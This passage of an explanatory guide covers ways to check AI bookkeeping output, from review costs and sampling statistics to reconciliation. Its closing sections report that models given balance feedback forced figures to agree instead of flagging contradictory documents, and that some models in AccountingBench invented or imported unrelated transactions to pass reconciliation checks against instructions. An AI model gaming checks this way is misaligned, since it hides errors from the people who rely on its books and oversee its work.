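The loss per error varies widely with the type of error and the document. A misread amount may require half an hour of apologies and a second payment, which together cost the firm well under $95. A wrong tax code that leads to a penalty may cost far more. Lockey and Gillespie note that Deloitte Australia apologized in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in a report for which the Australian government was paying A$440,000. Several days of expert review would cost little by comparison.

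The rule understates the value of catching a systematic error because it treats each error as separate. If a reviewer notices a wrong code on a foreign invoice and tells whoever writes the model's instructions, the firm may prevent 50 errors a month. The firm loses that benefit if the reviewer only corrects the entry.

Lijo extends the calculation to how long a reviewer should spend on each output. Suppose that finding an error takes κ minutes on average if one is there, fixing it takes R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes of somebody's time later. Let ε be the chance that the output contains an error the reviewer hasn't found yet. In Lijo's model, one more minute of checking finds it with a probability of about ε / κ and saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to the one minute it costs:

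ε × (c − R) / κ = 1, which gives ε = κ / (c − R)

If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and wastes ten hours if it gets through, ε is 5 / 590, or 0.85%. The formula doesn't include the model's error rate, so a reviewer who follows this rule will let errors through on 0.85% of outputs whether the model gets 2% or 20% of them wrong. A better model only shortens the review. Once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

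This result depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that an output has at most one error that matters and that the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo has not tested it on people. If it holds, halving the time it takes to find an error would halve the share of errors that get through, so a screen that puts each entry beside the matching part of the invoice could improve accuracy more than a better language model would.

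### The case against reviewing everything

Reviewers also change correct answers to wrong ones. The invoice firm's model gets 9,850 invoices right each month. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of those, the review adds about 99 errors while removing 105. If new errors cost as much as old ones, the review would pay for itself only if each error cost more than about $1,540, instead of $95. If the reviewer wrongly changed more than 1.07%, the ledger would be less accurate than with no review.

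How serious this is depends on the task. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided groups were wrong on about 15% of all questions where the model was right, but the researchers had picked questions that both people and models found hard. In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure in a table that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. A printed amount leaves much less room for such mistakes, so the objection is weak there. It is strong for judgments, such as whether a customer's email counts as a complaint, and for rules the reviewer only half knows. A firm can estimate the damage by having a second person check a sample of the reviewer's changes.

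Another objection is that the reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. A full-time clerk who works about 160 hours a month has 58 seconds for each of 10,000 invoices. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables and still missed many errors, although they had only one figure to judge in each. A clerk who has to approve the supplier, date, amount and tax code in 58 seconds can't check them all properly. But the clerk's name is on every approval, so managers can blame the clerk when an error gets through.

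*Looks Fine to Me* found a milder version of this in the laboratory. One participant, who understood the expected output but not all of the code, accepted the code after running the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that final approval alone does not make users meaningfully responsible, because they may not understand the work well enough to judge it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that the problem can get worse over time if expert reviewers resign and the organization replaces them with junior staff who trust AI content more and approve it faster.

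None of these sources measures how many firms use reviewers this way, and a firm may do it without meaning to. Feigh argues that workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output need the time, training and authority to verify it. The invoice firm could check whether the clerk can look up the tax rule during working hours and hold back a batch of entries without a manager's permission. If not, the clerk is approving entries without the time or authority to verify them.

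### Making an approval mean something

Defenders of full review reply that these faults come from badly designed reviews. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) argues that human oversight makes work safer when it follows a defined procedure. The steps include working out the answer independently, recalculating figures from the original inputs, quoting the evidence for any discrepancy, and introducing one known error. The procedure grew out of a chemistry exercise, but a firm that handles invoices could adapt most of it.

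For large payments, the reviewer could type the amount from the invoice before seeing the model's entry. This dual run of a single field prevents the reviewer from simply agreeing with the model. For other entries, the reviewer could click on the place in the invoice that supports the amount and select the tax rule that supports the code. Selecting a rule would also show the reviewer whether the firm has one for cases such as foreign suppliers.

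The firm should ask for this evidence whether the reviewer approves an entry or corrects it. Beck and colleagues start from the idea that people have no reason to favor one answer over another when both take equal work. Requiring evidence only for corrections would make them more work than approvals, the same imbalance that led participants to accept more wrong figures. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge the answers and a different group correct the rejected ones.

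Recording evidence takes time. Suppose it raises the cost of a review from $1 to $1.50 and the catch rate from 70% to 90%. The firm would spend another $5,000 a month to catch 30 more errors, or about $167 each. It might ask for evidence only on tax codes and large amounts, and accept a plain approval for the rest.

Planting known errors among the entries can show whether reviewers are reading them. It also makes errors more common, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect, and gives the firm specific misses to discuss with the reviewer. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support for such feedback. After participants saw how their first three solutions performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check than before, but they recognized more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

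A firm that plants errors to test its reviewers has to remove every one before the entries reach the ledger. It also has to plant the right kinds. Misread amounts are easy to invent, but reviewers are relatively good at catching them. Planting a wrong tax code on a foreign invoice is harder, because someone at the firm has to know the right code.

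## Spot checks on a sample

At $1 a review, the invented firm would spend $10,000 a month to have a clerk review all 10,000 invoices, or $300 to review a random 300. The clerk can correct only the errors in that sample, about 3% of the month's errors, so the firm is mainly paying for information about the other 9,700 invoices. How much it learns depends on how it picks the sample and whether the clerk recognizes the errors in it.

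### How many items to check

Suppose a share p of all outputs contains a certain kind of error. An output picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n outputs picked at random are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one such error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Miscoded foreign invoices make up 0.5% of the firm's total, so a sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). For a 95% chance, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error's share of the total. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or 598 for the foreign invoices.

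| Share of outputs with the error | Chance that 50 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of invoices, so a firm with a million invoices a month would need the same 598 checks, although a firm with 10,000 would need only about 580. At 50 checks a month, the invented firm would take a year to reach 600, and by then the model would have miscoded about 600 foreign invoices.

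A reviewer who knows the right code would find the fault on the first day by deliberately checking one foreign invoice. Random samples also depend on the reviewer recognizing the error, because the formula gives only the chance that the sample contains one. If the reviewer catches only a share d of such errors, p × d replaces p in the formula. A catch rate of 70% raises the number of checks from 598 to 855. If the reviewer doesn't know the tax rule, d is zero and they won't catch the error however large the sample is.

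### What a clean sample shows

If a reviewer finds no errors in a random sample of n items, the error rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 items contain no errors, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than 5% of such samples would be error-free. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 items.

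This limit applies to the average over all invoices, so errors could be more common in a particular group. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no foreign invoices, so it could show no errors even if the model gets every foreign tax code wrong.

The sample also has to include the outputs where errors could be. If a model picks out complaints from customer emails and staff read only the emails it picks, they will never see a complaint it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking the selected items, however many, cannot put a useful limit on how many relevant ones the system left out. Someone therefore has to sample the emails the model set aside.

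*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude models to decide which studies to include. To check for wrongly excluded studies, an engineer who couldn't see the models' decisions judged a random sample of 322 studies. The models had excluded two of the 53 studies the engineer included, or 3.8%. With only 53 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

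Measuring an error rate takes more checks than detecting an error. For a margin of plus or minus e at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Sample-size calculators often assume a proportion of 50%, which gives the largest sample size. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) used this assumption to check a model that had screened 8,482 research sources, and calculated a sample of 368 for a margin of error of five percentage points. The model's votes agreed with the researchers' 96% of the time, but only 11 of its 368 votes were "yes", so the sample provides little evidence of how reliable its "yes" votes are.

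At an error rate near 1.5%, checking 368 invoices would give the firm a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, too wide to tell a good month from a bad one. To reduce the margin to half a point, the firm would need to check about 1,850 of the 10,000 invoices. Ratings from a second model may reduce the number of human checks needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many are still necessary, based on how well the model's ratings predict the human ones.

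### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories faced a similar problem long before language models. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for inspecting samples at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and the US military used sampling to test bullets in the Second World War. *Test Product for Acceptability*, part of an engineering statistics handbook, points out that testing every bullet would have left none to ship. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, includes office work such as billing records among the method's uses and suggests that staff inspect every item from a period if the sample contains too many errors.

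An acceptance sampling plan consists of a sample size and the largest number of errors allowed. Take the plan "check 80, accept if at most 2 are wrong". The chance that a large batch passes is the sum of the chances of finding exactly zero, one and two errors:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ + 80p(1 − p)⁷⁹ + 3,160p²(1 − p)⁷⁸

Here 3,160 is the number of ways to choose two items from 80.

| Error rate in the batch | Chance of passing |
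|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 88% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 8% | 4% |

The plan works well for distinguishing a 1% error rate from an 8% one, but poorly for distinguishing 1% from 3%. A larger sample would make the smaller difference easier to detect. In a textbook example with a batch of 500, the sample grew from 51 items to 226 when the error rate at which the plan should usually reject the batch was lowered from 15% to 8%.

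If staff inspect and correct every rejected batch in full, they also limit the average error rate that remains. With this plan and 10,000 invoices, that rate can't exceed about 1.7%, however many errors the model makes. This limit holds only if the full inspection finds every error, which human reviewers seldom manage.

The calculation assumes that the 80 items are a random sample of the entire batch. Suppose a scanner fault ruins every invoice on one of the month's 20 working days, and the model makes no other errors. The month's error rate is then 5%, and a random sample from the whole month passes 23% of the time. But if the clerk takes all 80 from a single day because that is easier, the sample fails only if that day is the bad one, so the month passes 95% of the time.

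The plan also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors will measure a 5% error rate as 3.5%, which raises the batch's chance of passing from 23% to 47%.

A random sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group of items, even if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If the tax code fault were the model's only error, the batch would have an error rate of 0.5% and would pass 99% of the time. The textbook defines a batch as items "accumulated under conditions that are considered uniform", and a mix of domestic and foreign invoices doesn't fit that definition if the model handles them differently. The firm could treat the foreign invoices as a separate batch and check all 50.

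ISO 2859-1, an international standard derived from the American military's tables, adds switching rules for a continuing series of batches. Inspection gets stricter after failures, and samples can shrink after a long run of successes. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that users who ignore these rules lose the standard's protection. A small firm might use only the simplest version, allowing fewer errors in the next sample after any rejected batch.

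### Sampling by kind and by risk

Since a random sample mostly contains ordinary items, the firm can add a few of each rare or risky kind. A monthly check might cover 300 random invoices plus 10 foreign ones, 10 credit notes, the 20 largest amounts and 20 from new suppliers. These 360 checks would cost $360.

The firm then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a reviewer finds errors in one of 100 domestic invoices and in all 20 of the foreign invoices checked. The raw error rate is 21 out of 120, or 17.5%. But foreign invoices are only 0.5% of the total, so the estimate for all invoices is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 100%, or about 1.5%.

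*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scored machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by risk and sampled more of the riskiest. A panel of models, not people, judged the 3,000 sampled translations. It found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest. The rate in each of the other groups was between 1.4% and 4.6%. Because the sample had a larger share of risky translations than the whole collection, its error rate was 6.9%, while the estimate for the collection was 2.9%. A reviewer who began with the riskiest group would find major errors many times faster than one who picked at random.

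A sample may miss small categories entirely unless each one gets a minimum number of checks. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 papers the team had excluded, including at least two from each of 41 categories. Seven belonged in the review. After weighting by category, the estimated share of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%.

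Auditors combine the same two approaches. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, compared the methods of seven large firms in its 2023 review, *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. All seven let their teams test selected "key items", such as very large transactions, before sampling the rest. But the teams rarely recorded why they chose those items. Some wrote only that they tested everything above a certain amount, without explaining why that amount mattered.

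Some teams also wrote "random" in their files when they had picked items by hand and without a system. A person picking by hand may skip documents that are hard to find or read, which are the ones a model is likely to misread. The invoice firm can avoid this by adding a column of random numbers to its spreadsheet, sorting by it and taking the first 300 rows.

Another option is monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar an equal chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. This suits a firm that worries about overpaying, but it would rarely pick small bills from a foreign supplier.

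The confidence level required can also depend on the risk. The audit firms generally required 90% to 95% confidence for a significant risk, about 70% for a medium risk and 33% to 50% for a low one. These levels included evidence from other tests. If the invoice firm relied on samples alone, it would need to find no errors in 299 items to rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, in 120 items for 70% confidence and in 69 for 50%.

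### Charting the error rate over time

If the model gets 1.5% of invoices wrong every month, the plan of checking 80 will reject about 12% of months by chance, and the rejected months will be no worse than the others. A monthly chart of the results is more useful for a process the firm runs itself. *Attribute Sampling Plans* recommends such charts over acceptance plans when supplier and customer belong to the same company.

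Suppose reviewers check 300 random invoices each month and usually find errors in 1.5% of them, an average of 4.5. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.015 × 0.985), or about 2.1. Factories typically investigate a result more than three standard deviations from the average. Here the upper limit is 10.8, so 11 errors in a month would call for an investigation. Chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

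The chart is slow to show moderate changes. If a model update doubled the error rate to 3%, the count would cross the chart's limit in only about 30% of months. Rerunning the fixed test cases on the day of the update would often catch the problem sooner. The chart doesn't show faults that existed at launch, because they are part of the average. A falling count may mean that the model has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking closely.

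### Estimating what reviewers miss

Planted errors can help distinguish those two explanations. Suppose a colleague adds 20 wrong entries to a large sample, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 35 real errors. The reviewer's catch rate is about 14/20, or 70%. If the rate is the same for real errors, the sample contained about 35 / 0.7, or 50, real errors, and the reviewer missed about 15 of them.

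An estimate from only twenty planted errors is rough. The true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the number of real errors could be between 40 and 77. The method also requires that the planted errors be as hard to find as the real ones, and that finding one error doesn't change the reviewer's chance of finding another.

Reviewers also flag correct entries, which can inflate the estimate. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an experiment with AI reviewers, used sham defects as well as planted ones and corrected its results with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to invoices, the formula is

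true error rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

where p is the share of ordinary invoices that the reviewer flags, s is the share of planted errors flagged, and f is the share flagged among invoices known to be correct. If these are 3%, 70% and 2%, the true error rate is about 1.5%. Dividing 3% by 70% without the correction would give 4.3%. The firm can avoid the formula if somebody confirms every flag before counting it as an error.

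Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed without using planted errors. Suppose they check the same invoices separately. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so about four remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

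Since work by Eick and colleagues, software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The paper gives a variant for small numbers, which adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. Here the variant gives 39.8.

Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists works only if the second reviewer is no more likely to find the errors the first found than the ones the first missed. Usually the second is more likely to find them, because both reviewers notice the obvious errors. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If neither reviewer knows a foreign tax rule, invoices miscoded as a result appear on neither list, and the estimate leaves them out.

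Reviewers with different strengths cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is far too high. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case in which the AI tool that had built a document found almost none of the document's false citations and arithmetic errors, while a second tool found nearly all of them. Two reviewers like these share almost no findings, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by the number of shared findings. The firm should therefore estimate each kind of error separately, using reviewers who know the relevant rules and don't see each other's notes.

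### Internal auditors' rules of thumb

Internal auditors often use fixed sample sizes to check whether an organization follows its own procedures, such as a manager's approval of each payment. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory*, from a company that sells audit software, gives typical sizes of two items for a monthly procedure, eight for a weekly one, and 30 for anything daily or more frequent. The FRC found that the audit firms it studied tested between 10 and 60 items for a procedure carried out many times a day. The Chartered IIA's *Q&A* (2024), from a professional body for internal auditors, explains that the profession's global standards don't specify sample sizes and that each organization should set its own according to risk.

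McKinney (2022), in the magazine *Internal Auditor*, calls guidelines such as "sample 25" shortcuts that hide how much assurance the auditor gets. For a procedure performed 1,000 times, checking 25 items gives 68% confidence with a margin of error of ten percentage points, and 90% confidence with the same margin requires 64 items. Even if all 25 items are correct, the error rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. A random sample of 25 invoices would have only a 12% chance of including a foreign one.

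Allowing for a failure requires a larger sample. Two of the firms in the FRC review let auditors accept one failure if they test 40 items instead of 25. Finding no failures in 25 items, or one in 40, gives 90% confidence that the procedure fails no more than about 9% of the time.

These small samples can make sense for auditors, who also rely on other evidence, but they make less sense for a firm that has no other check on its model. The FRC found several audits where even the professionals had overestimated their other evidence and tested too few items.

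Advice on AI output is even less specific. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026) recommends a quick check for low-stakes internal work and a careful review of anything that feeds a key decision, but gives no sample sizes. The FRC's website instead asks readers to report any errors in the sampling review, disclosing that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF and that no human verified it.

### Sampling in legal document review

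In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. Lawyers now use language models to sort large collections, and the other side has good reason to ask what the model missed. The usual measure is the elusion rate, the share of documents the model rejected as irrelevant that are actually relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the rejected documents.

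On July 7, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California entered a protocol that covers AI document review in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) explains that the parties agreed to disclose which AI model they use and every instruction they give it, and to report later changes to those instructions within three business days. They must also sample the rejected documents at a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents by the usual formula. According to Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*, the order says the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that are actually relevant, "shall not exceed 3%".

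A model can miss many relevant documents even when its elusion rate is low. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 documents and selects 5,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. If 3% of the other 95,000 are relevant (the elusion rate), the model missed 2,850 and found just over half of the relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about any search for something rare.

Courts don't always require a company to show the other side the results of its sample checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on June 30, 2026, LinkedIn's AI tool made the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples of each type of decision. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the court refused to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates (the estimated share of documents marked irrelevant that were actually relevant) because the plaintiffs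 had not identified a specific deficiency. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had marked as irrelevant. That case involved an older kind of sorting software. Berman and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the rulings to what the parties had agreed beforehand.

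The reliability of a spot check also depends on the judgment of the person who reads the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a test of the AI tool Relativity aiR on 45,004 documents about opioids. An expert read a random 1,000 and marked 73 as relevant. The tool had found 87.7% of these, but with so few relevant documents the 95% interval runs from 78% to 94%. The lawyers who did the first review had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman conclude that neither set of judgments is an infallible reference. A firm that checks how a model sorts customer emails could find similar disagreements between its reviewers.

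### Finding the cause of each error

Suppose the invoice firm checks 300 random invoices and finds four misread amounts and one foreign invoice with the wrong tax code. The error rate is 5 out of 300, or 1.7%. If the firm tolerates error rates up to 2%, it will accept the month's work and correct the five entries, but it won't fix the fault that produced the wrong tax code.

One wrong tax code in a sample of 300 entries suggests about 33 in a ledger of 10,000, but doesn't show which entries are wrong. Someone who knows the cause can find them, including those from earlier months, by filtering the ledger by country.

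The international standard on audit sampling requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of errors as well as project them to the whole. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023), written for legal document review, likewise includes both a quantitative and a qualitative assessment.

For every error, the reviewer should record the wrong value, the right value and a likely reason. Someone then checks five more invoices that share the suspected cause. For example, if the model misread a smudged invoice but read five other smudged ones correctly, the error was probably random and only needs to be counted. If it gave a foreign invoice the wrong code and did the same with five others, the firm should correct every affected entry and change the model's instructions.

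The firm can't tell whether the correction worked by rechecking the invoices that exposed the fault, because it used those invoices to design the correction. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require fresh items for any new test. The firm would therefore need to pick out a few of next month's foreign invoices, because a purely random sample would probably miss them.

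## Reconciliation against independent records

Reconciliation can cover all 10,000 invoices in a batch because a spreadsheet or accounting program compares the records and people look only at the differences. A spot check of 300 would leave the other 9,700 unread. Reconciliation can also find invoices that the model never recorded, which a reviewer who reads only the model's entries will miss.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) defines reconciliation, a standard accounting procedure, as tying two sources together, identifying the differences, and explaining or correcting them. The procedure exposes a mistake only if the mistake isn't in both sources, so it matters where the second source came from.

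### Four checks that firms already have

Many accounting departments ran these checks long before they bought a language model.

| Check | What the firm compares | Who produced the second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Control total | The number and sum of the entries with the number and sum for the batch | The supplier, or whoever totalled the batch |
| Double entry | Debits with credits in each entry | The model, which writes both |
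| Bank reconciliation | Payments in the ledger with payments on the bank statement | The bank |
| Three-way match | The recorded invoice with the order and the delivery note | The buyer and the warehouse |

A control total is the number of documents in a batch, or the sum of their amounts, calculated separately from the entries. Suppose a supplier's monthly statement lists 12 invoices for $18,400, while the ledger has 12 for $18,100. A clerk who compares the two line by line will find the $1,900 invoice that the model recorded as $1,600. If the ledger had only 11 invoices, one would be missing. Errors can cancel out if one amount is $300 too low and another $300 too high, so a total for each supplier is a better test than one total for the month. Adding up 10,000 invoices by hand would take nearly as long as entering them, so it is better to use totals that already exist.

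In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two sides must be equal. This catches an entry with one side missing. It doesn't catch a misread amount, because the model uses the same reading for both sides. If it misreads an amount as $1,600, it records $1,600 as a cost and $1,600 as money owed. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) demonstrated this weakness by replacing every amount in correct entries for cryptocurrency transactions with 999.99. The entries still balanced and passed every check except the one on whether the accounting was materially correct.

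A bank statement is an independent check on the model's entry only if the amount paid didn't come from that entry. If the firm pays suppliers from its ledger, it will pay $1,600 for the misread invoice, and the bank statement will match the ledger. If the supplier collects its money by direct debit, the statement will show $1,900 against the ledger's $1,600.

In a three-way match, the firm compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what it agreed to buy, and the delivery note, which records what arrived. If the order is for 20 chairs at $95 each and the warehouse counted 20 chairs, the model's entry should be $1,900. This check happens before payment, so it can prevent a wrong payment. But some firms write the order only after the invoice arrives. If someone copies the amount from the model's entry into the order, the two will match even if the invoice shows a different amount.

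### What they find among the 150 errors

Suppose the invented firm has purchase orders written in advance for 8,000 of its 10,000 invoices, including 80 of the 100 with misread amounts. Matching invoices to orders finds 75 of those 80 errors, because the firm ignores differences of less than 2% and the other five are smaller than that. The remaining 20 misread invoices, such as rent and electricity bills, have no order. Suppliers collect 12 of them by direct debit, so the firm can find those errors by comparing the recorded amounts with its bank statement.

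| Check | Misread amounts found, of 100 | Wrong tax codes found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0 | 0 |
| Matching to orders | 75 | 0 |
| Matching direct debits to the bank statement | 12 more | 0 |
| Comparing the tax code with the supplier's country | 0 | 50 |

Matching the order, invoice and payment finds none of the wrong tax codes because all three show the same total. An accountant who saw every total agree could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the foreign invoices were correct.

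Matching also produces differences that the model didn't cause, such as short deliveries and price changes. If 3% of the 8,000 invoices have one, the clerk must settle 240 of them as well as the 75 misreadings. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, the 315 differences cost about $790, or $10.50 for each misread amount found. Full review cost about $95 for each error it caught. Some of the 240 will also be supplier overcharges, which are the original reason firms match invoices.

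The tax code check is a single spreadsheet formula that flags any entry with a foreign supplier and a domestic tax code. The supplier's country has to come from the supplier file, which staff filled in when they first dealt with the supplier, and not from the model's reading of the invoice. Like a reference answer, the formula will be wrong if whoever wrote it has the tax rule wrong. Some foreign suppliers may be registered for tax locally, and the formula would flag them by mistake unless it included an exception for them.

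A firm that can write such a rule could use it to assign the codes instead of the model. Mistakes that nobody has thought of are harder to catch. A broader test compares each tax code with the one the clerks used for the same supplier before the firm introduced the model. This would flag all 50 invoices even if nobody suspected a problem with foreign suppliers, provided the clerks had coded those suppliers correctly. Comparing this month's codes with last month's would flag none of them, because the model produced both.

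### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

The tax code fault is invented, but models tested on real transactions also got amounts right more often than categories. Khattab and colleagues gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organizations. Each model had to reproduce the entry that the organization had posted in its books. In the best of three attempts at each task, the models got 97.8% of amounts right on average, but chose the right main account only 56.3% of the time.

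Each organization had its own list, typically of more than 500 accounts. Models often chose a generic account when wallet names or past transactions indicated a more specific one. Most of the wrong entries still balanced, so a double-entry check would not have caught them.

The 56.3% figure may overstate the problem for ordinary bookkeeping. Cryptocurrency accounting depends heavily on each organization's conventions, and no auditor had confirmed that the posted entries were right. A model that chose a different but defensible account was marked wrong. Even so, the test suggests that firms reconciling only amounts are checking the part of the work that models do best.

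Benchek and colleagues describe a case in which two records matched because both omitted the same fees. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, was asked to reconcile a fictional law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the corresponding account in its general ledger. The model found that both balances were $0.00 and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract attorneys as ordinary expenses when they belonged in the client-cost account.

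The model had opened the attorneys' bills but not the document explaining how to treat them. It found a labelling mistake worth $2,950. To find the larger error, somebody would have to start from the bills and check where each one should have gone. The invoice firm could similarly pick ten foreign invoices from its mailbox and trace each one to the ledger.

### Balance sheets that contradict their own entries

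Some firms may want the model to do the reconciling too. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 sets of documents from made-up businesses. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them into invoices, bank statements and contracts, so the researchers knew the exact answer for every set. Each model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report the closing balance sheet. In 230 of the sets the documents contradicted each other, and the model was supposed to identify the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

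For the other 480 sets, the researchers scored both the balance sheet the model reported and the one that accounting software produced from the model's entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet exactly right | Balance sheet from its entries exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
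| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

For four models, the balance sheet calculated from the model's entries was correct 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the one the model reported. The models had written usable entries but added them up wrongly. A firm can avoid this error by posting the entries to its accounting software and using the software's totals instead of the model's.

If the model also states a total, staff can easily compare it with the software's total, but agreement proves little. Grok-4.3's two scores are close partly because it submitted only 40% as many entries as it should have, and its totals could agree with that incomplete set. A document count, one of the oldest control totals, would have shown that something was missing.

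The citations were less accurate than the amounts. In a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it gave the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citing reduced that share by 1.4 percentage points, while giving the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. This is a reason for the invoice firm to give the model one invoice and its order at a time instead of the whole month's folder.

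The models spotted some kinds of contradiction far more often than others. Across all six models, they correctly identified 98% of bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed payments, but only 37% of cases where a document applied the wrong place's tax rules and 23% of cases where the papers didn't support a claim to recover tax. A model checking the invoice firm's ledger might therefore be good at finding mistakes that a formula can find, but poor at finding wrong tax codes.

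### When a model tries to make the books balance

Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving the models feedback. Software compared each reported balance sheet with the one implied by the model's entries and returned the differences, for example that current assets were $2,800 too low. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. In the three model families they tested this way, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

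The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they identified fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Qwen 3 235B. Gemini 3 Flash's share fell by 13, which could be chance. The researchers' explanation is that after a model missed a contradiction, the list of differences it received steered it toward making the figures agree when it should have reported that they couldn't.

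None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the scores are a poor guide to the results a firm would get now. The documents were also cleaner than real ones, with no handwriting or missing pages. But the trade-off could arise wherever a firm tells a model to keep working until a difference disappears.

An earlier test on a real company, AccountingBench, found a more serious version of the problem. In 2025 Penrose, a New York research team, had models close a software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data, and compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later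 they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

Errors accumulate because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Suppose a model records a $12,000 annual insurance bill as a January cost instead of spreading it at $1,000 a month. January's costs are $11,000 too high, and February opens with $11,000 of prepaid insurance missing. The cash account agrees with the bank throughout. According to Public Accountant, the models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before correctly interpreting the source data, then had difficulty correcting them.

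The models nevertheless passed the test's reconciliation checks. Penrose's explanation, which readers quote in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, is that some models made the numbers add up by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones, although they had been explicitly told not to. Several readers pointed out that people do this too. Accountants call the invented entry a plug.

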